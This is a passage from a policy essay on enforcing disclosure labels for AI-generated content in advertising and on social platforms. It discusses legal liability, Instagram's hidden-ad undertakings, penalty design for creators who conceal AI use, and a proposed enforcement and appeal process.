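The AI Act's labeling duty does not fall on brands that leave decisions about AI to their agency. According to the National Law Review, New York's duty covers advertisers, including their agents and employees, but only if they have "actual knowledge" that the ad contains a synthetic performer. A brand that never asks how its agency made an ad is therefore safer under both laws than one that asks and then forgets the label.

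Lawmakers could fix this by requiring brands to ask, in writing, whether a sponsored post contains realistic AI content, and to keep the answer. A brand that didn't ask would share the penalty, but a creator who lied would bear it alone. This resembles the UK's shared responsibility for hidden ads. This requirement would not help with the many AI posts that have no sponsor.

Liability is simpler inside a company. When an advertising agency uses AI, the European Commission counts the agency, not the animator or designer following its instructions, as the deployer. This is sensible because the agency decides whether its ads get labels, and an employee may have no say.

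A toolmaker does not know what a creator will do with a video, so it would be unfair to punish the toolmaker when the creator fails to label it. But the toolmaker can add a provenance signal to every file, and a tool that adds none makes thousands of creators harder to check. One fine for a missing signal could therefore do more than many fines for missing labels. The last extension for toolmakers expired on 2 December 2026 (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

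On the same day, the EU began to ban AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, with fines of up to 35 million euros or 7% of turnover. A label would do little for the person in such an image, so banning these systems is better than requiring labels.

Platforms are the hardest case because they often have the best chance of finding undeclared AI content, but the AI Act does not make them liable for merely hosting it. Authorities can instead use the Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to enforce their own terms, including any rule that users must label AI content. Oddly, this means YouTube and TikTok can be penalised for neglecting their labelling rules, while X has less to enforce because it has no such rule for creators.

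Legal scholars cited by Rijsbosch and colleagues also doubt that a platform would have to remove a post if its creator breached the AI Act's duty to label it. Leaving penalties entirely to platforms would be risky too, because in Wu and colleagues' model a platform interested only in profit eventually stops punishing concealment.

### What Instagram promised about hidden ads

The UK has already tried making a platform share responsibility for disclosure. In October 2020, after an investigation by the CMA, Instagram's owner gave it formal undertakings. Instagram would ask users whether they had received anything for promoting a product and, if so, require them to disclose it. It would open its "Paid partnership" tool to everyone, and use software to find likely hidden ads and report the influencers to the brands they were promoting.

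When the ASA rechecked 122 British Instagram accounts in 2024, about half of their ads still lacked an adequate label, even though this system had an excellent design, with a question, a check and a report to somebody who could act on it. Nobody can tell how much of the measured improvement since 2021 was due to Instagram.

There seem to be no public figures on how many likely ads Instagram's software found, or how many brands acted on the reports they received. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the software missed most hidden ads or brands ignored the reports, and these failures would need different remedies.

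A regulator negotiating over AI labels should therefore ask platforms to meet a labelling target as well as provide a labelling tool. It could upload AI-generated files with intact provenance signals, as researchers already do, and require platforms to label at least 95% of them, compared with the roughly 65% that Rijsbosch and colleagues measured. A platform that missed the target would pay a penalty without anyone having to prove a creator's intent.

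### Small and certain, or large and rare?

Suppose one platform catches 20% of undeclared AI posts and takes one post's earnings each time. Another catches 1% and takes 20 posts' earnings. On either platform, each undeclared AI post costs its creator a fifth of a post's earnings on average, so a creator who cared only about the average penalty would respond the same way to both.

People may not respond the same way. There is no direct evidence on AI labels, but trials with people on probation show that small, quick and predictable penalties are promising but don't work everywhere. In Hawaii, judges immediately jailed those who failed a drug test or missed an appointment, usually for a few days. In a randomised trial with 493 people, Hawken and Kleiman (2009) found that participants were 55% less likely than others on probation to be arrested within a year. But when Lattimore and colleagues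 (2016) tested the approach with more than 1,500 people in four other places, it did not reduce arrests overall.

Tax is a closer comparison, because taxpayers also declare facts that an authority may not know. Kleven and colleagues (2011) randomly assigned audits and warning letters among more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. People who had been audited or sent a letter threatening an audit declared more of the income that only they could report. Neither the audits nor the letters changed how much they declared of the income that employers and banks had already reported. By analogy, a credible threat should matter most for AI content without a provenance signal. But a platform, unlike a tax authority, often doesn't know who it is dealing with.

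A small penalty can encourage the behaviour it is meant to deter. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied Israeli day-care centres that introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. More parents then came late, apparently because they now saw the extra time as something they could buy. A creator might similarly treat a small charge as the price of hiding AI use. The penalty should therefore be larger than what she gains, and the platform should describe it as the consequence of breaking a rule.

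For AI labels, the deciding factor is the harm done by mistakes. A wrongly accused creator loses the income from one post under the lenient scheme and may recover it on appeal, but under the severe scheme she loses the income from 20 posts, which she may need for rent. Severe penalties are also hard to enforce on new accounts, because their owners can abandon them rather than pay.

### Repeat offenders

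Penalties that rise with each offence protect honest creators, who are less likely to be flagged repeatedly than people who deliberately hide AI use. Suppose a platform wrongly flags 0.5% of genuine posts. A creator who publishes 100 genuine posts a year has a 39% chance of at least one wrong flag, but only a 1.4% chance of at least three. Someone who hides AI use in 100 posts, with a 10% chance of detection each time, is almost certain to be flagged at least three times.

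This assumes the mistakes are independent, and they probably aren't. If a classifier mistakes one creator's studio lighting for AI, it may do so every week. Someone who posts 1,000 genuine videos a year would also get about five wrong flags on average. The platform should therefore count only flags that a human reviewer has upheld, and account for how much the creator posts.

New York's law raises the penalty for later violations, and several platforms have strike policies, but none seems to have published evidence of an effect. In the nearest experiment, which concerned hate speech, Yildirim and colleagues (2021) warned Twitter users who followed recently suspended accounts that they could lose their own accounts if they kept using hateful language. The users posted less of it for about a week. That is encouraging for a first warning, but such a short effect suggests that the platform would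 have to follow it up. The American influencers who received official letters about hidden ads but faced no further action largely carried on hiding them.

Penalties that rise with each offense don't work well against a person with 30 accounts, who can be a first-time offender 30 times. Platforms could link penalties to the bank account that receives the money. This would catch people who mass-produce AI videos for income, but not people who want influence and never ask to be paid.

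### Leniency for creators who own up

Creators who correct a missing label before anyone catches them should pay smaller fines than those who wait. The AI Act allows this, because authorities setting a fine can consider how they learned about the breach, including whether the offender reported it, and what the offender did to limit the harm.

Free corrections would be easy to exploit, however. Suppose a post gets 80% of its views in the first two days, and a label costs 7% of the earnings from views after it appears. A creator who hides her use of AI for two days and then adds the label loses 1.4% instead of 7%. If correcting late also costs her 10% of what the post has earned so far, she keeps about 91% of what she would have earned without a label, compared with 93% if she declares at the start.

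A 10% charge is too low for posts that would lose much of their value if labeled. If a label would halve a post's value, a creator who waited two days to declare would keep 0.82 of that value, compared with 0.50 for declaring immediately. The platform could limit the offer to creators with clean records, but some people would still use it once and then disappear.

Competition authorities offer leniency to the first member of a price-fixing cartel who confesses. Miller (2009) found that the pattern of American cartel cases after a 1993 reform was consistent with this policy both exposing cartels and deterring new ones. Leniency works partly because each member fears that another will confess first. A creator working alone has no such fear, but a sponsored post involves both a creator and a brand, so a regulator could spare whichever of them first reported an undeclared AI scene. It is unclear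 whether a brand would report an influencer over a missing label.

### A regime from upload to appeal

A hybrid regime combines creators' own declarations with other checks and penalties for concealment. The example below traces the skincare influencer's video with the AI-generated cheek through one such regime. The regime relies mainly on the platform, because only the platform can act before most people have watched the video. The exact numbers are proposals that a platform would have to test.

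1. The upload form asks whether AI made or changed anything realistic in the video, and what. She cannot skip the question. If she answers yes, viewers see a label such as "AI made the close-up of the cheek". Platforms already ask similar questions, but the benefit of a more specific label rests on small studies.

2. The platform reads the file's provenance signals before publishing. If she answered no and a signal shows that AI generated the close-up, the form shows her the conflict and asks again. If the signal is clear, the label appears whatever she answers. Upload tests show that automatic labelling works when platforms read the signals. The second question is conjecture, though it should catch honest mistakes cheaply.

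3. If there is no signal, a classifier checks the video, including when she answered no. A suspicious result leads to a private message, without a label or a penalty. She has 24 hours to correct her answer free of charge or send the original footage. The Danish letters and the Twitter warnings give some borrowed support for this step. The deadline is a guess.

4. A human reviewer examines the video if she disputes the flag and the video is spreading quickly, or if the platform is considering a penalty. The ASA's monitoring shows that software can narrow down the posts that experts need to read. Nobody has shown that reviewers can do equally well with convincing AI content, which is why the original footage matters. If the reviewer remains unsure, the platform drops the case.

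5. If the reviewer finds that she hid the AI scene, the platform adds the label, tells viewers that she had not declared it, and withholds the post's advertising income. It also informs the skincare brand, as Instagram promised to do with hidden ads. If she comes forward after the 24 hours but before the reviewer decides, she loses only 10% of the income so far. The case for these amounts comes from arithmetic, not from an experiment.

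6. A third upheld case within a year stops all her posts from earning money for a month, and further cases can cost her the account. The platform passes serious commercial cases to the authorities, who can fine her or, where the law allows, the brand. Fines for hidden ads in Germany offer some borrowed support. The number of strikes is conjecture.

7. She can appeal to a reviewer who did not make the original decision, and the platform must answer within three days. Until then it holds her money without spending it. If she wins, it pays her in full, deletes the strike and removes the label, including the statement that she had hidden something. In mid-2025, Gao and colleagues found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that offered an appeal against a wrong AI label, so there is little experience to draw on. Each platform should publish how many appeals succeed. If more than about one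 in ten does, it should suspend penalties based on the classifier until it has found the cause.
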